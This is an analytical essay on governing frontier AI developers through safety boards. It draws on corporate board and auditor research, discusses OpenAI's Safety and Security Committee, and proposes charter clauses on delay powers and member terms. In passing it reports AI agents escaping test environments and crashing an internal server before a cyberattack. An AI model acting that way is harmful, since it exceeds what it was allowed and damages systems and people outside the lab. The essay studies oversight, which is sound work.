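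The biggest difference is what counts as a good outcome. Adams and Ferreira ask which board is best for stockholders, who may reasonably give up some monitoring in return for a more profitable company. People harmed by a cyberattack get no share of those profits, so a board meant to protect them should be less willing to make that trade. For a safety designer, the case for friendly boards is mainly useful as a warning that a tough board can backfire if it lacks access.

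### What happened when company boards monitored more

Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, looked for this trade-off using data from 1998 to 2006 on companies in the S&P 1500, a US stock index. These companies' boards have committees that audit the accounts, set executives' pay and nominate directors. The study counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of these three committees.

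Boards that monitored intensely did better on all three measures of oversight. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor financial results, their executives received less excess pay, and their companies' reported earnings depended less on accounting estimates that managers can adjust.

The companies did worse in areas where directors' advice should help. Their acquisitions took longer to complete and performed worse. They spent less on research and development, and their patents were of lower quality. Their market value was lower relative to their assets. Faleye and colleagues found larger losses among companies that needed more advice, as one would expect if weaker advice was partly the cause.

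However, companies do not adopt such boards at random. A company in trouble might both tighten its monitoring and make poor acquisitions, so the comparison can't establish that monitoring caused the losses. Acquisitions and patents are also indirect measures of advice, and a fall in risky innovation is not clearly bad for AI safety. A stricter board might lead a developer to postpone an unpredictable model, which could make the public safer even if investors lost money.

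Two explanations of the losses point to different designs. Directors who sit on several committees may just be short of time. The share of independent directors serving on multiple committees rose from 48% in 2000 to 61% in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, as new oversight duties added to their workload. A safety board with that problem needs more members or staff. Faleye and colleagues put more weight on trust, arguing that a chief executive who doesn't feel supported by the board will stick to routine projects. A separate adviser might solve that problem, but more staff won't.

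Adams later surveyed directors for *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, which provides some evidence about trust. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in boardroom discussion than directors whose chief executive often asked them for advice. Directors with closer personal ties to management considered their advisory role more important. These answers fit the model, but they are self-reported, and quiet directors might drift into monitoring rather than become quiet because of it.

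### Auditors who also consult

Accounting firms once did a lot of consulting for the companies they audited. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limits the other services an accounting firm may sell to a public company it audits. The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. Most tax advice is still legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

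The banned services can leave auditors judging their own work. An auditor who designed a company's accounting system would have to judge the figures it produced, much as the safety board in June has to judge the monitor it recommended in March. Consulting fees also add to the pressure on auditors to keep their clients happy. But consulting can help an audit, because an accountant who has worked inside a company may know where to look for errors.

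Researchers have disagreed about whether consulting fees harm audits. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies paying their auditors relatively more for other services made larger adjustments to their earnings and more often narrowly met or beat analysts' forecasts. But *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found that most of the link between these fees and the adjustments disappeared after accounting for companies' financial performance.

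Auditors are supposed to warn when a struggling company may not survive another year. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to give this warning. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found that companies that bought more tax services from their auditors later made fewer corrections to their accounts, perhaps because the auditors knew them better. Fees for designing information systems or running internal audits had no consistent link with corrections.

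That last finding weakens the case for separating design from approval, since it concerns two of the services that the law banned for fear of self-review. It is a reason to expect that some boards will judge their own advice fairly. But a company corrects its accounts only when someone finds an error, so the data may not show the errors that self-reviewing auditors miss. Auditors also face lawsuits and professional discipline, which members of a safety board may not. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues described earlier, people who had advised one side gave biased estimates even when they earned more for accuracy.

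The mixed evidence supports a narrow ban better than a broad one. Congress stopped auditors from doing particular jobs that they would later have to check, but it did not forbid them to help clients understand accounting rules.

### Three arrangements

A developer can give **one body both roles**. For example, the whole board might advise on the monitor in March and vote on it in June. This arrangement needs the fewest experts, and the board can connect a bad test result with a worry that an engineer mentioned months before. But the board still ends up reviewing its own advice, and engineers may stop sharing their worries if the board is tough.

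A developer can set up two bodies, so that an advisory council recommends the monitor and an oversight committee judges it. OpenAI planned an advisory council for cybersecurity, the Frontier Risk Council, which would bring experienced security practitioners "into close collaboration" with the company's teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Members of such a council can work closely with engineers without having to approve the result.

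How candid the developer is with the advisers will depend on what they pass on to the overseers. If the advisers tell everything to the board in the example that intervenes half the time, the developer is 10 worse off for confiding in them, just as if there were one body. If they tell it nothing, the developer can confide in them freely, but the overseers may never learn about the monitor's faults. A sensible compromise is to share test results and known faults with both bodies and keep rough ideas and half-formed doubts with the advisers. Advisers should be free to break that confidence if they learn that the developer is hiding a serious danger.

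The third option is **one body with separate panels**. Some members advise on the monitor, while others stay out of those discussions and judge it. Members can swap roles for the next safeguard, so the board gets more use out of scarce experts. All can work under the same security rules and read the same test results. The weakness is that members may soften their criticism because they are judging colleagues they see every month, who may soon judge them.

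| Arrangement | What the developer is likely to share | Self-review | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with both roles | A lot if the board is gentle, less if it is tough | High | Weak scrutiny of the board's own ideas |
| Two bodies | A lot with advisers; overseers need a right to the facts | Low if no members overlap | Two sets of experts, and more people with access to secrets |
| One body with separate panels | Somewhere in between, since panels may talk | Lower, but judges may spare colleagues | A larger board and careful record-keeping |

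None of the studies above compares these arrangements at AI companies, so the ratings are judgements. Two bodies seem best for decisions that could lead to a catastrophe, if the developer can find enough people for both. Separate panels are a reasonable second choice for a small developer or a narrow field. A single body with both roles may be good enough when mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

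### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* divides release decisions among its Safety Advisory Group, its management and the SSC. The advisory group is a team of internal safety leaders, as OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. For a model that may be dangerous, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Staff test the model and send the group a report on its capabilities. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper study.
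2. If it has crossed one, staff send a second report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
3. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and recommends stronger ones or different release conditions.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
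5. The SSC can review that decision and demand reports, and the board of directors it belongs to can reverse it.

The main strength of the design is that the people who gave the advice do not carry out the final check. If management rejects a warning from the advisory group, the SSC can ask why. The group can also ask outside experts for an independent opinion on the evidence, but it does not have to.

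The advisory group can still be reviewing its own advice, because it both recommends safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. Its members may also lead the teams that build or test the safeguards. OpenAI tells the group to try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable guidance for an adviser, but it could discourage an overseer from asking for a long delay.

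The SSC has had a self-review problem of its own. It first spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and recommending changes. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI adopted the recommendations and announced that the SSC would become an independent committee overseeing those processes. The committee had recommended unifying the company's safety frameworks, and it would also approve the new framework. Giving general advice like this compromises a committee less than designing a monitor, because it can still find that staff applied a sound process badly. It would find it harder to conclude that the process was unsound.

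Information can also be lost between the steps. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, so the people whose decision is under review help choose what the reviewers hear. The committee was also to meet regularly with safety and security staff, which helps, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff to check what it was told. All but two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of its restructuring. Those two, Kolter and Christiano, are both on the SSC.

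The release of Astra in September 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell who recommended a model's safeguards and who checked them. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the higher of two danger thresholds. The company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI did not mention the advisory group or the SSC in that announcement or in its safety overview on release day, though both bodies may have reviewed the model thoroughly.

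OpenAI also had not settled the standard in advance. The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models and called for a halt in development until the company had specified them. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them. The delay does suggest that the company took the threshold seriously. But an overseer will struggle to show that safeguards fall short when the same organisation chooses both the safeguards and the passing standard at about the same time.

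The division of work has also become less clear. Not For Private Gain points out that the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 omits several of the advisory group's duties, including judging whether safeguards are sufficient. When OpenAI published the new framework, it described the older one as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. By November, the company no longer promised that the advisory group would review its decisions. A designer who copies the 2025 chain should make each step compulsory, because otherwise the middle steps can lapse while the bodies at either end stay in place.

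### Sorting the tasks

The same people can give general advice on method and oversee the developer, but nobody should both design a particular safeguard and approve it. A board member can explain how attackers usually get around monitors and still judge a monitor fairly, because its failure would not show that the explanation was wrong. If the member picked the monitor, its failure would count against their choice. So before taking on a task, a member can ask whether their recommendation would be part of the reason if the safeguard failed. If so, someone else should approve the safeguard.

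| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Explain common attacks and good ways to test monitors | Advisers or overseers |
| Set the catch rate that the monitor must reach | Overseers, before the developer builds it |
| Choose or design the monitor | Developer, with help from advisers |
| Decide whether the monitor is good enough | Overseers who had no part in choosing it |
| Respond when the monitor fails its test | Overseers identify the fault; advisers suggest repairs |
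| Investigate an attack that the monitor missed | People who neither designed nor approved it |

Overseers are most likely to start designing safeguards after a failed test. An engineer whose monitor has missed one attack in five will naturally ask what would satisfy the board. The overseers can require the monitor to catch 95% of these attacks, but if they recommend a different monitor, they acquire a stake in its success. They may sometimes have to suggest a repair anyway, in an emergency or because nobody else knows enough. The board should then record who suggested it and bring in someone new for the next review.

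The rule should also cover advice that the developer turned down. A member who recommended a different monitor may judge the developer's choice too harshly. Harshness is less dangerous than leniency, but it can waste months of work and give the developer a fair complaint against the board. The member can still give evidence about the monitor's weaknesses without voting on it.

Under this rule, the five-member board from the risk table would quickly run short of eligible reviewers. The security researcher and the engineer would advise on the monitor in March, leaving only the aviation official, the professor and the lawyer to judge it in June. The professor would also have to stand aside unless the laboratory had replaced the developer's grant. That might leave a retired aviation official and a public health lawyer to assess a cybersecurity safeguard. They could hold the developer to the catch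 rate set in March, but they would need an outside specialist to judge whether the tests were realistic. If the developer wants to keep its board to five, it should budget for that specialist from the start.

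## Writing the board's powers

After deciding who will judge the cyberattack monitor in June, the designer has to set out in the charter what those people can do if they think the model isn't ready but the developer wants to release it. Legal authority isn't enough on its own, because employees and investors can make the consequences of using a power so serious that the board gives way, as OpenAI's directors did in November 2023.

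### The November 2023 crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company at the time, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits (Time). On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he had not been consistently candid with them (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition*, 2025). Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that the concerns also included "his resistance of board oversight" (Click2Houston, 2026).

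The dismissal lasted five days. A majority of employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). Venture capitalists and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also pressed for his return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any employees who left with them, California Insider reported. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had helped remove Altman, then signed a letter supporting his reinstatement. Sutskever told the court that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted for the dismissal, left the board.

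The directors had the legal authority they needed. Professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, testified that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, as Piedmont Exedra reported. But this firing threatened almost everyone whose cooperation the board needed. Employees held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and Microsoft's offer meant they could leave together without being out of work.

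A simple calculation shows why the size of a decision matters. Suppose a decision by the board would cost an employee an amount *L*, a threat to quit has a chance *q* of reversing it, and making the threat costs the employee *c*, mainly because they might have to carry it out. On money alone, the threat is worthwhile only if:

*qL* > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *q* is 50% and *c* is $100,000. If the chief executive's dismissal would reduce the value of the employee's shares by $1 million, the threat is worth $500,000 and the employee will make it. If a three-week delay to a model would cost the employee $20,000, the threat is worth only $10,000, so the employee won't make it. A delay just before the company sells shares to the public could cost far more, and if it cost the employee $300,000, the employee would threaten to quit over that too. An offer like Microsoft's lowers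 *c*, which makes any decision harder to enforce.

Money may not have been the employees' main motive. Many probably thought that Altman was a good leader or that the board had treated him unfairly, and the directors had told them little that might change their minds. Employees may also care less about a release date than about who leads the company. The episode is still a good reason to doubt that a board whose only sanction is a very large one can use it.

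### How the SSC acquired its powers

OpenAI's new board set up the SSC in May 2024. Earlier that month, two leaders of the company's safety work had quit, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee, so he was helping to review his own company's safety decisions. The committee began as an adviser, with the 90-day review described earlier.

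That September the SSC became an independent oversight committee, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. By then the committee had reviewed the safety tests for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

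Three months later OpenAI proposed a restructuring that could have left the committee with nothing to oversee. The nonprofit would have given up control of the business and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, opposed this, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 both officials said they would not object to the revised plan, subject to conditions, several of which concerned the SSC.

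California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the fuller version of those conditions:

- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair cannot be a director of the company.
- The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
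- On safety and security, the SSC's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority.

The third condition may be the most valuable because, without it, a developer could answer any objection by showing that the model had met the developer's own standard. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among OpenAI's commitments there.

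Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). That authority is now harder to take away, because under the California agreement disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither side can end the agreement alone. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Others doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its control. One critic, Weissman, called that control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

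### How the SSC has used them

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, besides the delays from data requests mentioned earlier, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which published these parts of the transcript, found them encouraging and rated OpenAI as compliant with the condition on halting releases.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a safety board at a leading AI developer has slowed releases. He was under oath, but he was describing his own committee, and nobody has published which models were delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could also mean that the committee asked only for delays management already wanted. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas the agreements let the SSC require them. A request may work just as well when the committee has that power, but outsiders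 still don't know what would happen if management refused.

Not For Private Gain's main complaint is that the documents defining the committee's power are secret. The California agreement refers to a written consent of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board granted the SSC its authority. OpenAI has not published that consent or the contract that is supposed to contain the approval right, and it has not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's articles of incorporation don't define the term either. Both lead groups in a coalition that has campaigned against the restructuring. They may be wrong about OpenAI's motives, but their factual point matters because outsiders can't check whether the committee is using all its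 powers without knowing what those powers are.

Managers sometimes delay a model themselves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Managers may be more willing to stop when they know that a committee could stop them, but they would have done the same if they were simply worried, so the episode is weak evidence about the SSC's influence.

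### Is a narrower power easier to use?

Unlike the dismissal of Altman, the SSC's delays caused no public revolt. The calculation above predicts this, since each employee loses much less from a delay. The person whom the board overrules also keeps their job, and the board can lift a delay once the developer fixes the problem, whereas it is harder to dismiss someone provisionally.

The comparison is still weak evidence. It rests on one dismissal and two formal requests about which little is known. OpenAI also had a different board by 2024, and the delays may have been short or conveniently timed. A six-month halt to a flagship model, ordered shortly before OpenAI's planned share offering, would be a much harder test.

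An agreement with a regulator could make a delay power easier to use. Members can tell angry colleagues that they have a legal duty to act, which makes the decision look less like a personal attack, and they may face consequences if they do nothing. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC failed, for commercial reasons, to stop a dangerous release. But Kolter's testimony does not establish whether the two requests came before or after the agreements, so the requests are not evidence that the agreements helped.

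Regulators have interests of their own, and an attorney general might hesitate to upset a company that matters so much to the state's budget. The California agreement opens by describing the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there. About half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026 was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

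In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. The suit also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the 2025 agreement. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

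The suit makes the threat of state action more believable, but Bonta filed it four months after the attack. A regulator is too slow to decide whether an imminent model release should go ahead. It can be more useful by preventing the developer from quietly weakening the powers of a board that makes that decision. With that protection, a narrow power to delay releases is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A charter should still keep both if possible, because the board may have to dismiss a chief executive who ignores a delay.

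### The clauses a charter needs

**Scope.** The charter has to define "safety", because otherwise the developer can avoid a review by calling a decision commercial. Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on mental health. But a chair's interpretation does not bind the developer or the next chair. Not For Private Gain has asked, for instance, whether the SSC had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the published documents don't settle whether it should have.

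A list of topics will soon be out of date, so the charter should define the board's scope by harm. It could cover any decision that might materially affect the chance or severity of serious harm to people outside the company, and give examples such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and damage to users' mental health. The board itself should decide whether borderline cases fall within its scope. To keep the board from drifting into ordinary business, the charter can require it to name the harm whenever it takes up a decision.

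**Events that trigger review.** A board that reviews only public releases would have had no reason to examine the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, because they involved unreleased models. OpenAI's agents had crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the attack followed. The SSC's general remit covers "model development and deployment", but the only halt the California agreement mentions is a halt to release. The SSC's power to require safeguards might extend to stopping a test or a training run, but a charter should state that power explicitly.

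| Event | What the board checks | Notice the developer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Training run likely to produce a much more capable model | How staff would contain the model and stop the run | 14 days before |
| First use inside the company with access to the internet or important systems | Monitoring, and limits on what the model can reach | 14 days before |
| Public release, or removal of a safeguard | Test results and remaining risks | 14 days before |
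| Escape from a test environment | The cause, and whether similar tests should stop | Within 24 hours |
| Restart of tests after an escape | Whether the repair works | Before the restart |

The developer should not be the only judge of whether one of these events has happened. OpenAI decides when a model has reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as it did with Astra. A charter can add triggers that leave less room for judgement, such as a score on a named test or the amount of computing power used in a training run. It should also let any two board members call a review.

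**Power to delay or halt.** The charter should say that the safety board can "require" a delay, not just "request" one, and whether it can act alone. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave the power to the Safety and Security Committee "along with the full board", which leaves some doubt about what happens if the two disagree. The 2025 agreements are clearer because they give the power to the committee.

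Six leading AI companies, including OpenAI, made a much weaker promise in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each agreed to set up a committee of directors to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Such a committee might learn that a monitor misses one attack in five and still have no power to delay the release. A developer that already has such a committee could turn it into a safety board by adding a delay clause.

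**Answers in writing.** A board that both advises and oversees will make many recommendations it doesn't want to impose. Meta's Oversight Board has both binding and advisory powers. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. It doesn't have to follow the board's recommendations about its general rules, but it must answer them publicly within 60 days.

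The board used both powers in a single case in June 2023. It ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video. It had a duty to answer the recommendation, so two months later it publicly declined to suspend the accounts and gave its reasons.

The share of its recommendations that the company adopts is an unreliable measure of such a board, because it depends on what counts as adoption. One of Meta's standard answers is that a recommendation describes work it already does. Counting those answers as adoption credits the board with changes it did not cause. A board can also raise the share by recommending only what the company will readily accept.

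The principle behind Meta's division of powers applies to AI developers, though the fit is imperfect because a ruling on one post costs Meta very little, while delaying a model may cost a developer millions. In the monitor example, the board's decision that the model must wait would be binding, but the developer would only have to respond to the board's suggestions for repairing the monitor. It might have 30 days to accept each suggestion, reject it with reasons, or give a date for a decision. The developer should also report when it has carried out each suggestion it accepts, since accepted recommendations can go unimplemented for years.

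**Silence.** Suppose the developer asks to release a model and the board doesn't reply by the deadline. If silence counts as approval, the developer has an incentive to send the board 900 pages the night before. If it counts as refusal, a divided or lazy board can block the model for months without giving a reason.

A better rule starts counting the board's time to decide only when the board has a complete file. The California agreement does this with the notices that OpenAI's nonprofit must send before certain major changes, such as a change of control. A notice that lacks any of the required information does not count as filed. The charter would need to list what a complete file contains, or the board could delay the start indefinitely by asking for one more test. If the board doesn't decide in time, the decision should pass to someone else.

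**Amendment.** Even the strongest delay clause gives little protection if the developer can delete it the week before a release. The SSC's authority, including its power to stop a dangerous model, comes from the nonprofit's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company. The California agreement requires advance notice of a material change to that authority, but it sets no minimum period and does not require the attorney general's approval. Oddly, the protection is more explicit for the nonprofit's headquarters, which the nonprofit cannot move out of California without giving 21 days' notice. It must give the same notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission.

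A charter should require the safety board's consent to any cut in its powers, along with at least 60 days' notice to the public and the regulator. It should also forbid amendments while a delay is in force. The designer then has to check the documents on which the charter depends, because a safety board can lose its authority through a change elsewhere even if its charter stays the same. For example, the OpenAI nonprofit can appoint the company's directors only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can choose to give up.

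### Model wording for a delay clause

The wording below suits a board of five, and lawyers would have to adapt it to the developer's legal form. "Covered activity" means any event in the table above that needs advance notice.

> By majority vote, the Board may order the Company to postpone or suspend a covered activity for up to 30 days if it finds a material risk of serious harm to people outside the Company. The order must state the risk, the evidence for it and the conditions the Company must meet. The Board must lift the order within five working days of receiving proof that the Company has met them. Four members may renew the order once, for up to 30 days. Any further extension requires the approval of the Appeal Panel, three people the regulator has appointed in advance. The Company may appeal to the Panel at any time. The Panel must rule within ten days, and the order remains in force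 until it does. The Company may not begin a covered activity until the Board approves it or 14 days have passed since the Board received a complete file. If the Board has not voted by then, the Company must wait for the Panel, which must decide within ten days. The Company may release an urgent security repair without waiting if it informs the Board the same day.

In the example, the developer submits a complete file on 3 June, with tests showing that the monitor catches 80% of attacks. The board had set a passing score of 95% in March. On 10 June, three of the five members vote for a delay until the monitor reaches that score. The developer improves the monitor and sends new results on 24 June, showing that it now catches 96%. The board checks the results and ends the delay on 1 July, after three weeks.

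If the monitor is still at 90% on 10 July, four members can extend the delay to 9 August. After that, the board has to persuade the panel to extend it further. This limit protects the developer from an indefinite ban, but a developer that expects the panel to side with it has a reason to wait instead of repairing the monitor. The panel should therefore ask whether the developer has met the conditions, and should treat a failure to try as grounds for an extension. The 30-day periods are a judgement, and a developer whose safeguards take months to build may need longer ones.

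Who hears appeals matters as much as the time limit. The company's own directors could hear them quickly, but they are the most exposed to pressure from investors. A court is independent and can decide whether the board exceeded its powers, but few judges could assess a cyberattack monitor in ten days. A standing panel can include people with the right expertise, and the regulator can appoint it without hiring its own engineers. The developer would have to pay the panel members a retainer even in years when it makes no appeals. If no regulator will appoint the panel, a professional body could, but it would have no legal power to make the developer obey.

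## Appointing, paying and removing members

The delay clause protects people only if three of the five members are willing to vote to use it. In the running example, the chief executive appoints all five for one-year terms. If he dislikes a delay, he can simply let their terms run out and appoint people who agree with him.

### Who chooses the members

Company directors seem to go easier on a chief executive who was already in charge when they joined. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the share of directors at large US companies who had arrived after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results, and their pay was higher. Many of the directors who arrived later passed the usual tests of independence. Counting only the independent directors who had arrived before the chief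 executive predicted how strictly a board monitored better than counting all the independent ones.

The measure is hard to apply to a young company. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding in 2021, so every director joined while he was chief executive, including those he had no power to choose. A better test for a safety board is who picked each member and whether the chief executive could have blocked the choice.

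The best evidence for taking that choice away from the overseen company comes from the Gujarat pollution audits mentioned earlier. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to commission these audits, and each factory normally hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, which they selected at random. The new rules ran for two years:

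- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that the rules, rather than the auditors' characters, made the difference.

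The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Smoke also has a true particulate level that a second engineer can measure. Someone could rerun the tests on the cyberattack monitor in much the same way, but a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable can't be checked by repeating a measurement.

A safety board could still use a lottery to select its members. In the earlier example, ten of the fifty candidates already saw little danger in the developer's models, and the developer could fill all five seats from those ten. If someone drew five names at random instead, the ten would get a majority only about one time in 20. A pure lottery might fill every seat with lawyers, though, so names should be drawn within categories, such as two seats for security specialists and one for someone who has investigated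 accidents.

An outside body, such as a regulator or a professional society, should draw up the list of candidates. The developer should be able to object to a candidate for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but the outside body should decide whether the objection is valid. If the pool is too small for a lottery, the outside body can appoint the members itself. It may then start to favour certain candidates. A professional society in AI is also likely to have members who work for the developer.

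### How long members serve

Two boards each have five members. On the first, every member has a one-year term that the appointer can renew. On the second, members serve a single five-year term, and one term ends each year. Suppose a person who wants a compliant board gains control of appointments to both.

| Time since the hostile appointer took over | Seats replaced: one-year, renewable | Seats replaced: five-year, staggered, non-renewable |
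|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 1 |
| 2 years | 5 | 2 |
| 3 years | 5 | 3 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 |

The appointer can take over the first board within a year but needs three years to get a majority on the second. In practice the gap is larger, because the appointer may not need to replace anyone on the first board. Members who want another term have a reason to do what the appointer expects, and this incentive is absent on the second board because its members cannot serve again.

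A hostile appointer can weaken the board before the three years it takes to appoint a majority. Under the model delay clause, extending a delay beyond 30 days takes four votes, so the appointer can block an extension after two years, with two seats. Members also resign or fall ill. If each has a 10% chance of leaving early in any year, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the three remaining original members will leave within the first two years, which would give the appointer a majority a year early. The charter can prevent this by letting the remaining members fill any seat that falls vacant early, for the rest of that term only.

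Staggered terms protect bad members as well as good ones. If the developer has already captured the second board, an appointer who wants to reform it will need the same three years to do so.

Five years may also be too short for members to learn the job. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found that companies' value and financial performance rose with their outside directors' average tenure up to about a decade, then fell. Huang and Hilary attribute this to directors learning for years but eventually becoming too attached to management. Companies with stable boards may differ from others in other ways, so the study also looked at directors who died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average tenure closer to the best level and to fall when it moved the average further away.

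On a board with staggered five-year terms, the average member has served two and a half years, well short of that peak. But the study measured benefits to investors, and knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than knowledge of most industries. A designer who worries more about inexperience than about friendship with management could lengthen the terms to seven or eight years and keep the ban on renewal.

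The first members of a staggered board need terms of different lengths, from one year to five. They should draw lots for these terms, because otherwise the developer can give the one-year term to the member it likes least.

### Grounds for removal

Fixed terms achieve little if the developer can remove members partway through. A charter should list the grounds for removal, such as repeated absence, leaking confidential material or hiding a conflict of interest, and should leave out vague ones like "loss of confidence". Someone other than the developer, such as the appeal panel from the delay clause, has to decide whether a member's conduct meets one of those grounds.

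A reasonable rule can remove critics, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board later clashed with Unilever over political statements, and in November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued, alleging that Unilever had suppressed the brand's statements in support of Palestinians. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which in December 2025 introduced a nine-year limit on board service. The limit made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other members ineligible to serve.

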